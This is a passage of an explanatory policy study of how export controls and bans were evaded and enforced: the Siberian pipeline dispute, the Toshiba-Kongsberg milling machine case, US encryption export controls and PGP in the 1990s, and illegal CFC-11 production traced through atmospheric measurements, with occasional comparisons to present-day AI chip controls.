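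Unlike the other members, the United States often required foreign companies to get its permission before they resold American goods to another country or exported their own products containing American parts. Today's ban on moving Nvidia chips from Malaysia to China relies on the same claim to authority abroad.

Many foreign companies ignored this requirement. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies report, found that American companies and their foreign affiliates filed about 90% of re-export applications by value. Trade within such companies made up only 30% to 40% of US exports, so independent foreign firms must often have resold goods without applying. Compliance was better in the few countries, such as Switzerland, whose own law required importers to follow the exporting country's rules.

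### The Siberian pipeline

By 1981, West European companies had contracts to supply compressors and other equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Their governments saw the gas as a fairly cheap substitute for uncertain Middle Eastern oil and the equipment orders as a way to reduce unemployment, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*.

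On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the European compressors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). But the French company Alsthom held a General Electric licence and had the facilities to make the rotors itself, according to a second Congressional Research Service report (1982).

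In June 1982 Reagan closed that gap by extending the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American licences. The State Department had argued against this step in February, partly because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982).

European governments denied that Washington had the right to do this. The European Community argued that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, a test the International Court of Justice had confirmed. By that test, the French subsidiary of a Texas company was French. The new order also covered contracts that companies had already signed.

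The Europeans also did not accept the purpose of the ban. CoCom existed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and gas compressors had no obvious military use. After the crackdown in Poland, the United States had proposed adding oil and gas equipment to CoCom's lists, but the allies usually resisted such proposals, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

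The United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Hansard's *United States of America Sanctions* records the British trade minister Peter Rees saying that if Washington considered "the excess production of their Mid-Western farmers", it should also consider workers at British exporters. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that America's reluctance to bear the cost of its own sanctions damaged its credibility. Singaporean data-centre operators could make a similar complaint today, since they need licences for chips that Washington has approved for sale to China.

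### Orders to disobey

France ordered its companies to honour their Soviet contracts. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets a minister forbid companies from obeying foreign measures that damage British trade. Rees told Parliament that an order bringing the American re-export rules under the Act was "an essential legal preliminary" and did not release any company from its contracts (Hansard, 1982).

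These instructions gave companies less reason to obey Washington. A British company that did so would lose its Soviet contract and could face a fine at home. In West Germany, where the government approved of the French order, AEG-Kanis had a $265 million contract, and its parent company risked bankruptcy without it. Managers had little reason to feel guilty about breaking a foreign rule that their own government had rejected.

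The violations were easy to detect. In late August, Dresser France, a Texas company's subsidiary, shipped three compressors from Le Havre after the French government requisitioned them. The Commerce Department promptly cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology. *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) reprints such orders against firms in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain. In September the administration narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment, so the companies could again buy other American goods.

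Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982, about five months after he had extended them, while Poland was still under martial law. He said the allies had agreed to strengthen CoCom, coordinate their export credit and sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives. France immediately denied that it was party to the agreement.

Damage to the alliance is a more likely explanation than a change in European policy. NATO's foreign ministers had agreed in October on the need to settle the dispute as quickly as possible, according to Hansard's *Siberian Pipeline Project* (1982), and European firms were delivering equipment despite the penalties. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and gas began flowing west through it in 1984.

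### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker 50.8% owned by the electronics group Toshiba, obeyed the CoCom rules and refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. It lost the business, apparently to a French rival. When Soviet buyers returned a few years later, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports these details from an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned from a New York law firm.

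A milling machine cuts metal, and one that moves along or around more axes at once can cut more complex surfaces, such as propeller blades. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes. Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million and four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied computers and software to control the machines for about $10.4 million.

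These figures are sales, and the companies' profits are unknown. Their margins may have been large, because intelligence officials estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it obtained illegally. Smuggled AI servers sell in China at a similar mark-up.

Toshiba Machine needed an export licence from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). It told MITI that the nine-axis machines were a two-axis model for a civilian power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controller was for less advanced machines. When Soviet engineers visited the Japanese factory, Toshiba Machine's staff showed them only simple functions during working hours and demonstrated the rest once the plant was empty.

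MITI's inspectors did not question the application, and no official noticed that Toshiba Machine shipped a different machine from the one on the licence. The machine was two storeys high and weighed about 220 tonnes, but to spot the difference an inspector would have had to know how many axes it had. Wrubel reports that MITI had 34 CoCom inspectors and Norway had six officials overseeing export licences. Both governments accepted the rule but spent little on checking that companies obeyed it.

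### The letter and the cover-up

Kazuo Kumagai managed the Moscow office of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that had put the Soviet buyers in touch with Toshiba Machine. Around the end of 1985 he reported the sales in a letter to CoCom. According to Wrubel, Japanese officials said he had first demanded money to keep quiet, but this claim is contested. Pentagon officials said instead that they had discovered the sales by piecing together a series of clues.

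MITI questioned Toshiba Machine but made no progress, because the executives all told the same false story. Employees burned records in the factory's furnaces. The police did not raid the company until the spring of 1987, after the press had reported the allegations.

The delay protected the company from the most serious charges. Japan's three-year time limit on prosecution had expired for the machines themselves by the time police made arrests. Prosecutors could charge the company only over parts and software it had supplied later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. If MITI had uncovered the truth in early 1986, prosecutors could probably still have charged the company over machines exported in 1984.

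| Authority | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, March 1988 | Toshiba Machine | Fine of 2 million yen, about $15,700 |
| Tokyo District Court, March 1988 | Two executives | Prison terms of 10 months and one year, both suspended |
| Japanese government | Toshiba Machine | One-year ban on exports to communist countries, later lifted for China |
| Japanese government | C. Itoh, the export broker | Three-month ban on machine-tool exports to the Soviet bloc |
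| Norwegian government | Kongsberg's trading company | Closure, and criminal charges against its manager |
| US Congress, August 1988 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company | Three-year ban on imports into the United States |
| US Congress, August 1988 | The two parent companies | Three-year ban on most sales to the US government |

The criminal fine was less than 0.1% of the price of the eight machines. A Japanese official explained the light sentences by saying the executives were first offenders who had acted for the company and not for personal gain. That reasoning is poorly suited to corporate crime, because breaking the law for an employer can do as much damage as breaking it for personal gain.

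The export ban was a much heavier punishment. King's College London puts the lost sales at over $100 million, compared with $28.1 million for the illegal machines. If Toshiba Machine earned the same margin on both, the ban would have cancelled out the expected profit once the risk of punishment exceeded 28%. If the margin on the illegal sales was three times as high, the break-even risk would have been 84%.

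Even the largest reward under the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, 30% of the fine, would have paid Kumagai less than $5,000.

### Punishing the parent company

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of reporters. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reports that they proposed banning the whole group's products from the United States for two to five years, and Time put the potential loss at $2.8 billion a year. Congress passed a much milder law in 1988, which let Toshiba keep selling televisions and computers to American consumers.

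The parent company said it had not known about the sales until the police raid, though its chairman and president resigned. Penalties on a parent give it a reason to supervise its subsidiaries, but they also fall on employees who had no part in the decision. The managers at Toshiba Machine who made the sales would have borne little of a loss spread across the whole group.

Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export control violations from three years to five, extended the time limit on prosecution to five years and planned to increase MITI's CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. The National Academies note that MITI, which could previously restrict exports only for economic reasons, also gained the power to restrict them for reasons of international security. Norway proposed to extend its own time limit on prosecution from two years to ten and to introduce random checks of companies' internal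 procedures.

Businesses responded too. Nissan set up a committee to prevent CoCom violations, and other companies hired outside lawyers to look for past ones. A year after the scandal, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that enforcement was much tighter, "at least for now".

### Whether the machines made submarines quieter

American officials said Soviet shipyards used the machines to cut smoother propellers, which made submarines harder to detect. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion in response. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could measure the damage.

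The timing is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports that American authorities contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Only two of the nine-axis machines had been installed by December 1983, so these machines cannot explain any earlier improvement. Wrubel adds that officials later decided the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis machines had been used for aircraft carriers. The five-axis machines were not all running until late 1984.

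The Soviet Union had other ways to improve its submarines. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, had revealed how easily the US Navy could track them, and Soviet engineers made advances of their own. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Neither Toshiba nor the Pentagon was neutral, because Toshiba was trying to avoid sanctions at the time and the Pentagon was arguing for stricter controls.

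### Open defiance and hidden sales

The companies in the pipeline dispute delivered their compressors openly, so better detection would have made no difference. The United States could punish them only by withholding American goods, which also cost American exporters business. In the Toshiba case, detection was the main obstacle. Once the facts became known, the Japanese and Norwegian governments used their own police, courts and licensing powers against the companies.

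Toshiba Machine's lies suggest that Japan took the CoCom rule seriously enough to refuse an honest application. Dresser France did not need to relabel its compressors, because the French government wanted them delivered. But Japan's acceptance of the rule did little to prevent the crime. Japan's reforms came while the US Congress was threatening one of the country's largest companies, so American pressure may account for much of its response.

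The National Academies' panel found that the allies never seriously disputed the principle of keeping military technology from the Soviet Union, and that CoCom grew stronger during and after the pipeline quarrel. But the allies resented the American claim to authority over companies on their territory. The panel warned that controls that people strongly object to can gradually weaken compliance with the whole system. Southeast Asian governments have so far told data centres to follow the American chip rules, but they never agreed to those rules in a body like CoCom.

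### What the controls cost and achieved

The panel's consultants estimated that American controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985 and nearly 200,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion, and lost sales to the East for only $1.4 billion. The consultants compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom member applied the same controls, so their figure measures the cost of being stricter than the allies. American chipmakers are in the same position when foreign rivals can sell freely.

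In the panel's survey of 170 companies, 52% said they had lost sales mainly because of export controls, and 38% had customers who said they would prefer a non-US supplier. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to report such losses, and sales records seldom show why a customer went elsewhere.

Some of the evidence for the controls' benefits came from Soviet documents that French intelligence had obtained. About 70% of the Western items the Soviet Union sought and acquired were under some form of export control, so the controls often failed. But the Soviet acquisition programme met only about a third of its requirements each year. The panel concluded that controls made technology more expensive and harder to get but rarely stopped a determined, well-financed buyer altogether.

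A Defense Department study of 79 rejected licence applications for important technology estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $500 million to $1 billion a year. The panel doubted the figure because the study had not checked whether the Soviets obtained the same technology another way. The figure also can't be compared directly with the $9.3 billion, because the two estimates cover different transactions.

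Licensing officers also spent much of their time on harmless goods. American exporters filed 122,606 applications for individual licences in 1985, about four times as many as BIS processed in 2025. Of the 1985 applications, 90% were for sales to non-communist countries. Only about 13% of applications in the panel's sample involved very sensitive items. A US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

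*Balancing the National Interest*, the summary of a National Academies panel's report, recommended a shorter control list and an end to American re-export permits in countries with equivalent controls. It also recommended keeping sanctions like those on the pipeline separate from controls on military technology. According to the Multinational Monitor (1987), the report encouraged those in Washington who wanted looser controls, but the Toshiba disclosures that year worked against them. The panel thought personal computers and memory chips could not be controlled, because manufacturers made so many and sold them so widely that no licensing system could track them.

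## United States export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Personal computers were hard to control because there were so many of them, but somebody still had to carry each one across a border. Software is harder to control because anyone with one copy of a program can make a million more for almost nothing. The United States nevertheless spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption programs from going abroad, then largely gave up in January 2000.

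### What a longer key does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible string until one unscrambles the message, which is called a brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to try.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The table shows how long two machines would need to try every key. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council study that Congress had requested, describes the first, an $83,000 graphics computer that an MIT student used to break a 40-bit message in January 1996. It tested about 830,000 keys a second. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built the second in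 1998 for less than $250,000, and it tested 88 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Student's computer, 1996 | Purpose-built machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 41 bits | 2.2 × 10^12 | 31 days | 25 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 704,000 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^20 years |

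On average, a brute-force search finds the key after trying about half of the possible keys. A longer key adds very little work for the user, so anyone free to choose the key length can easily make a message too hard to break this way.

### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Until the 1970s, the main users of advanced cryptography were soldiers, diplomats and spies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, dominated the field in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government put encryption on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and military equipment, so exporters needed the department's permission. The NSA advised on whether a sale would harm national security.

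According to the National Research Council, the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, which intelligence officials did not expect to prevent forever. The second was to let the government examine new products and influence their design, since a company had to show officials how its product worked to get permission to export it.

In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs could leave the Munitions List if they used certain methods with 40-bit keys. The council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could export stronger products for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get licences to use stronger products in their foreign offices.

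By 1995 individuals could break exportable encryption. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting an order form sent to Netscape, which made the leading web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and noted that many people had access to as much computing power.

### Pressure without prosecutions

The government controlled large software companies mainly through licensing. It could refuse a munitions licence without giving a reason, the reason was sometimes secret, and the company could not appeal to a court. Officials told the council that they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had told them in preliminary talks that a product would be refused. The high approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how many sales the rules prevented.

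Some companies criticised the controls to the council only on condition of anonymity, because they feared officials would treat their next application badly. The council observed that a system based on officials' judgement needs trust, and that without it companies will see decisions as arbitrary.

The companies mostly obeyed the controls. In North America, Netscape sold a boxed browser that used keys of up to 128 bits, but it limited its downloadable version, which foreigners could also get, to exportable strength. Most American users chose the download because it was easier. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including password checks that it could have exported without trouble.

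No law limited the encryption that Americans could use within the United States, but companies saved money by making and supporting one version for all customers, so the export rule weakened the security of many Americans too. The FBI told the council that the controls might well have slowed domestic sales of encryption products.

Companies also had lawful ways around the rule. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which could then add its own. RSA Data Security, which owned the two approved 40-bit methods, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

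### Lost sales and foreign products

Software companies objected above all to losing customers. Their figures ranged from $160 million in known losses in 1993 to between $6 billion and $9 billion in annual revenue at risk. The council could not measure the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. Most buyers wanted a spreadsheet or an email program with encryption as one feature among many, so it was hard to tell which sales companies had lost because of the weak key.

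Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. The list overstated the foreign competition. The company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures, and the council found serious weaknesses in several of the foreign ones from the brochures alone. One British product accepted a one-character key. The Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption, the kind most businesses wanted.

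Still, the council worried about the future. A company that has installed a foreign system on thousands of computers will rarely switch back just because the US government has relaxed a rule.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to give telephones strong encryption while preserving wiretaps. The chip encrypted each call with an 80-bit key and sent that key along with the call, locked with a permanent key unique to the chip. The government split each permanent key in two and stored the halves with different agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and unlock the call.

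Buying the Clipper chip was voluntary, so criminals could choose another product. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose encryption keys the US government held. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after being told about it.

The chip also had a technical flaw. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could replace the extra block with a false one. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then go through, but police could not recover its key. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones.

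The administration then applied the idea behind the Clipper chip to software. In 1995 it proposed letting companies export 64-bit encryption products if an approved party held a copy of the keys. Privacy groups disliked this for the same reason they disliked Clipper, and a store of keys would also attract thieves.

### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email too strongly for anyone to break by brute force. In June 1991 somebody posted it on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Zimmermann said he had not posted it, and The Independent reported that a friend had.

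Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. He could have spent 51 months in prison if convicted, according to a news report reposted on Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted strong encryption to spread. In January 1996 the US Attorney closed the case without charges and declined to explain why.

PGP was openly available on foreign computers, so it was clear without any inspection that the program had left the United States. It was much harder to say who had exported it. The council found no formal document specifying whether posting a program on an American computer counted as exporting it, or whether the export happened only when a foreigner downloaded it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that a site could comply by keeping the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes. The site could publish the current name beside a notice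 restricting the software to Americans and Canadians, which would stop only foreigners who obeyed the notice.

Becker's model is of little use here, because whoever posted PGP earned nothing. Zimmermann's lawyer called the program "a political statement", as The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports, and donors around the world paid into his defence fund. In the terms used earlier, M was negative for people in this circle, who admired the distribution of PGP. A long prison sentence might still have deterred other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies already distributed.

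The council neither defended nor condemned the investigation, but it saw some logic in it from the government's point of view. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten American intelligence, but 20 million might, and people can make that many copies without any further help from the person who exported the first.

### Source code in print and in court

Programmers write software as source code, readable text that a computer translates into instructions it can run. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed the source code of several encryption programs. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export the book and a disk containing the same code. The department allowed him to export the book but not the disk.

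Cryptographers mocked the decision because a foreigner could type in the code. The council saw some sense in it, because typing takes time and introduces errors, and several small obstacles together may delay an adversary. But this obstacle was shrinking as scanners improved. In 1997, supporters of PGP took printed copies of its source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

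Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short code that nobody can reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because Snuffle could turn such a function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of English instructions and his academic paper. It dropped the claim about the paper after he sued.

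Bernstein won on appeal in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts tolerate least. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review the decision.

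The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The judges replied that speech keeps its protection even when it is also useful, but their ruling covered only source code, and they gave no opinion on finished programs. The ruling did not become a lasting precedent. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a larger group of judges to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they could, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

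### From 40 bits to no limit

In May 1996, the National Research Council published a report recommending that the government relax the controls without abolishing them. The council proposed letting companies export products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method the government had adopted in 1977, if they gave officials the technical details. It argued that the remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. Thirteen of the 16 members of the committee behind the report had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the secret evidence.

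President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department that December. Commerce began allowing companies to export 56-bit encryption, but only if they promised to develop products that let police recover the keys.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a machine built for the purpose to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. It wanted to disprove official claims that breaking DES would take months on computers worth millions of dollars. RSA Laboratories had set the encrypted message and could check the answer, so the group's campaign against the controls is little reason to doubt the result. The group published the machine's design only on paper because putting it on the Internet might have been a crime. In January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers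 found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999).

Commerce dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, so the council's main recommendation took full effect only after DES had stopped being safe. In January 2000 Commerce let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and exempted publicly available source code from licensing.

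The change had several likely causes. The government exempted source code while it was facing the rehearing in Bernstein's case, so the lawsuit probably influenced that decision. Bernstein's argument did not cover finished commercial products, but companies had been pressing for years to export them. Online shopping had also given millions of ordinary people a reason to want strong encryption.

### What the delay was worth

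The government's best argument for the controls is that a significant share of the traffic it intercepted around the world in the mid-1990s was still unencrypted. The council agreed that the controls had helped. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies sold comparable products with encryption built in, so when American products had weak encryption, users abroad often did too.

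The size of the effect is uncertain. Few Americans used encryption either, though they could buy it freely, so much of the low use abroad must have come from lack of interest. The comparison is imperfect, since the controls also weakened the products Americans used, but the rules probably don't account for all of the unencrypted traffic. Major powers also tended to develop their own encryption, which controls on American products could not stop them from using.

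The intelligence gained is secret, so outsiders cannot compare its value with the lost sales. A delay of several years was probably worth something to the NSA, but the rule was still causing harm 15 years after it ended. In 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which tricked browsers into using the old export-strength keys on websites that still accepted them.

### Opposition and free copying

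Comparing encryption hardware with software helps separate the effect of easy copying from the effect of opposition to the rules. The same law covered both, and the same companies and civil liberties groups objected, but nobody could copy a circuit board over a telephone line. The National Research Council found that the controls had limited exports of American hardware reasonably well, while software got around them more easily. This suggests that easy copying was the main reason, though the people who wrote free software may also have been more eager to defy the controls.

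Netscape and Microsoft opposed the export controls but complied by shipping products with weaker encryption. They did so because the government could search their offices and refuse them future licences, and because they had a great deal of other business to protect. Such firms lobbied rather than copy software illegally, and their lobbying changed the law.

Evading the encryption controls did not require widespread opposition to them, because software can be copied. One person willing to break the rules could supply the world with PGP even if every other programmer obeyed, whereas a chip reseller can divert only the servers he has bought. The published weights of an AI model are closer to PGP, since anyone who has them can make more copies.

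## Banned CFCs and diesel emissions: limits checked by outside measurement

Unlike the number of PGP copies that left the United States, which nobody could count, global emissions of a banned gas can be estimated to within about a fifth by sampling the air at a dozen or so remote sites. In 2018 scientists used this method to uncover illegal production that factory inspectors had mostly missed. In 2014 engineers with a portable exhaust analyser had found that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the official test.

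### The CFC phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are banned gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. The European Union stopped most production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, but China and other developing countries could continue until 2010. This gap guaranteed smugglers a cheap and plentiful supply, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that uses undercover investigators.

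About 80 million American vehicles built before 1994 had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and converting one to a safer gas could cost $300. Smugglers paid as little as $2 a pound for CFC-12 abroad and sold it for up to ten times that, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported in 1997. A smuggler who sells at ten times the purchase price makes money unless the authorities seize more than 90% of his cargoes. Federal agencies had seized 1.5 million pounds since 1994, while officials thought that smugglers had brought in at least 20 million pounds in 1996 alone. Even if all the seizures had happened in 1996, they would have amounted to at most 7.5% of the gas smuggled that year.

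Smugglers also avoided a federal tax on CFCs, which at one point exceeded 200% of the cost of making them, according to ACHR News' *Glancing back CFCs go to Washington*. The tax helped honest buyers spot smuggled refrigerant, since anything priced below the tax of $4.35 a pound was probably illegal. It also let prosecutors bring tax charges. Operation Cool Breeze, a task force in Miami that included tax agents, seized more than a million pounds and won 17 convictions. Many smugglers moved to the Mexican border. They had learned to "try it someplace else", one of the task force's customs officers told the Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*.

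From 1998 to mid-2003, American courts convicted 119 people of smuggling CFCs and similar chemicals and sentenced them to a total of 76 years in prison, an average of about eight months. EIA credits these prosecutions with deterring smuggling. But demand also fell in those years as owners scrapped or converted their old cars.

### Licences and false labels

Many smugglers exploited lawful exceptions by declaring that their cargo was in transit to Latin America or that it was recycled gas, which could still be traded freely. The German company Taifun bought new CFC-12 in China and sold it as recycled gas from German military stockpiles. A Belgian customer became suspicious when the cylinders arrived with Chinese markings. A laboratory then found no impurities in the gas, so it could not have been recycled.

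Taifun could buy CFC-12 for $2 a kilogram and sell it for $35. At those prices, the 650 tonnes of CFCs it imported would have sold for about $21 million more than they cost. In 2001 a court gave its director a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, about 1% of that sum.

In September 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, including used and recycled ones. Officials could then compare the exports one country reported with the imports another reported. Customs figures could already help officials detect smuggling. Between early 1999 and mid-2000 Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes of CFCs, though it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Traders were carrying the rest across the border into India, where the import tax was ten times as high.

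A licence controls only goods that the trader describes truthfully. In 2005 a Chinese exporter told EIA's undercover investigators that it had used up its export licence but could still ship CFC-12 in packaging for R134a, a legal substitute. Customs officers could detect this only by testing the contents of the cylinders.

### Rising emissions of a banned gas

Factories used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam, mixing it into liquid plastic to form the bubbles. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, but old foam still held more than a million tonnes, which leaked out slowly. As that stock shrank, scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster each year.

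Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017.

The researchers could convert that slowdown into tonnes because CFC-11 has no natural source, and sunlight destroys it at a rate they know roughly. The change in the atmosphere's stock is

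change = emissions − stock ÷ lifetime.

The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the mid-2010s, and a molecule lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 94,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the concentration fell by only one part per trillion a year, or about 24,000 tonnes, somebody must have released the other 70,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues did the calculation more carefully and estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, 13,000 more than the average for the decade before.

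Unusual winds high in the atmosphere could also have slowed the decline, and the researchers' three-dimensional models suggested these winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The gap in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, air carrying industrial chemicals from East Asia contained extra CFC-11 only after 2012.

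Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation. The share of the stock that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years. Leaks should also have risen first in rich countries, which installed the most foam in the 1970s, but American emissions had declined. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

### Tracing the gas to Shandong and Hebei

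Remote stations are good for measuring a global total because the air that reaches them is well mixed. To find a source, researchers need stations close enough to catch its plume before it disperses. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used instruments at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

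These instruments record the background level of the gas when the wind comes from the open ocean, and a higher level when the air has crossed a source. The researchers used weather data to trace where the air had been before each jump, then worked out which map of emissions best matched all the readings. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014 to 2017 than before 2013. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* places the increase mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

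That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station near enough to detect a plume.

### What inspectors found

Undercover investigators found CFC-11 more quickly than the government did. In EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11. One supplier said it saved 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne compared with the usual substitute, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. Several companies knew CFC-11 was illegal but told the investigators they used it because it was cheaper and made better foam, and none gave an objection to the treaty as a reason.

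One factory kept a stock of the legal substitute "just for show" when inspectors came. Another said local officials called before an inspection so it could shut down. The maximum fine was about $150,000.

The Chinese government described a much smaller problem. In late 2018 its inspectors visited 1,172 companies, tested products at 394 of them and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, according to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which reproduces the government's text. The environment ministry said it had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam, China Daily reported. In the summer of 2019, inspectors tested products at another 322 companies and sent samples from 37 of them to laboratories for a second test. If those tests confirmed violations at most of the 37, the violation rate was several times higher than in 2018.

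Officials also dismantled three hidden CFC-11 factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop. They found 43 tonnes of the gas there and enough raw material to make roughly 220 tonnes more. These amounts are very small compared with the increase in emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year. Production must have been larger than that increase, since most of the gas stays in the foam at first. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* puts worldwide production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Without the air measurements, the government could have cited its inspections as evidence that the problem was small.

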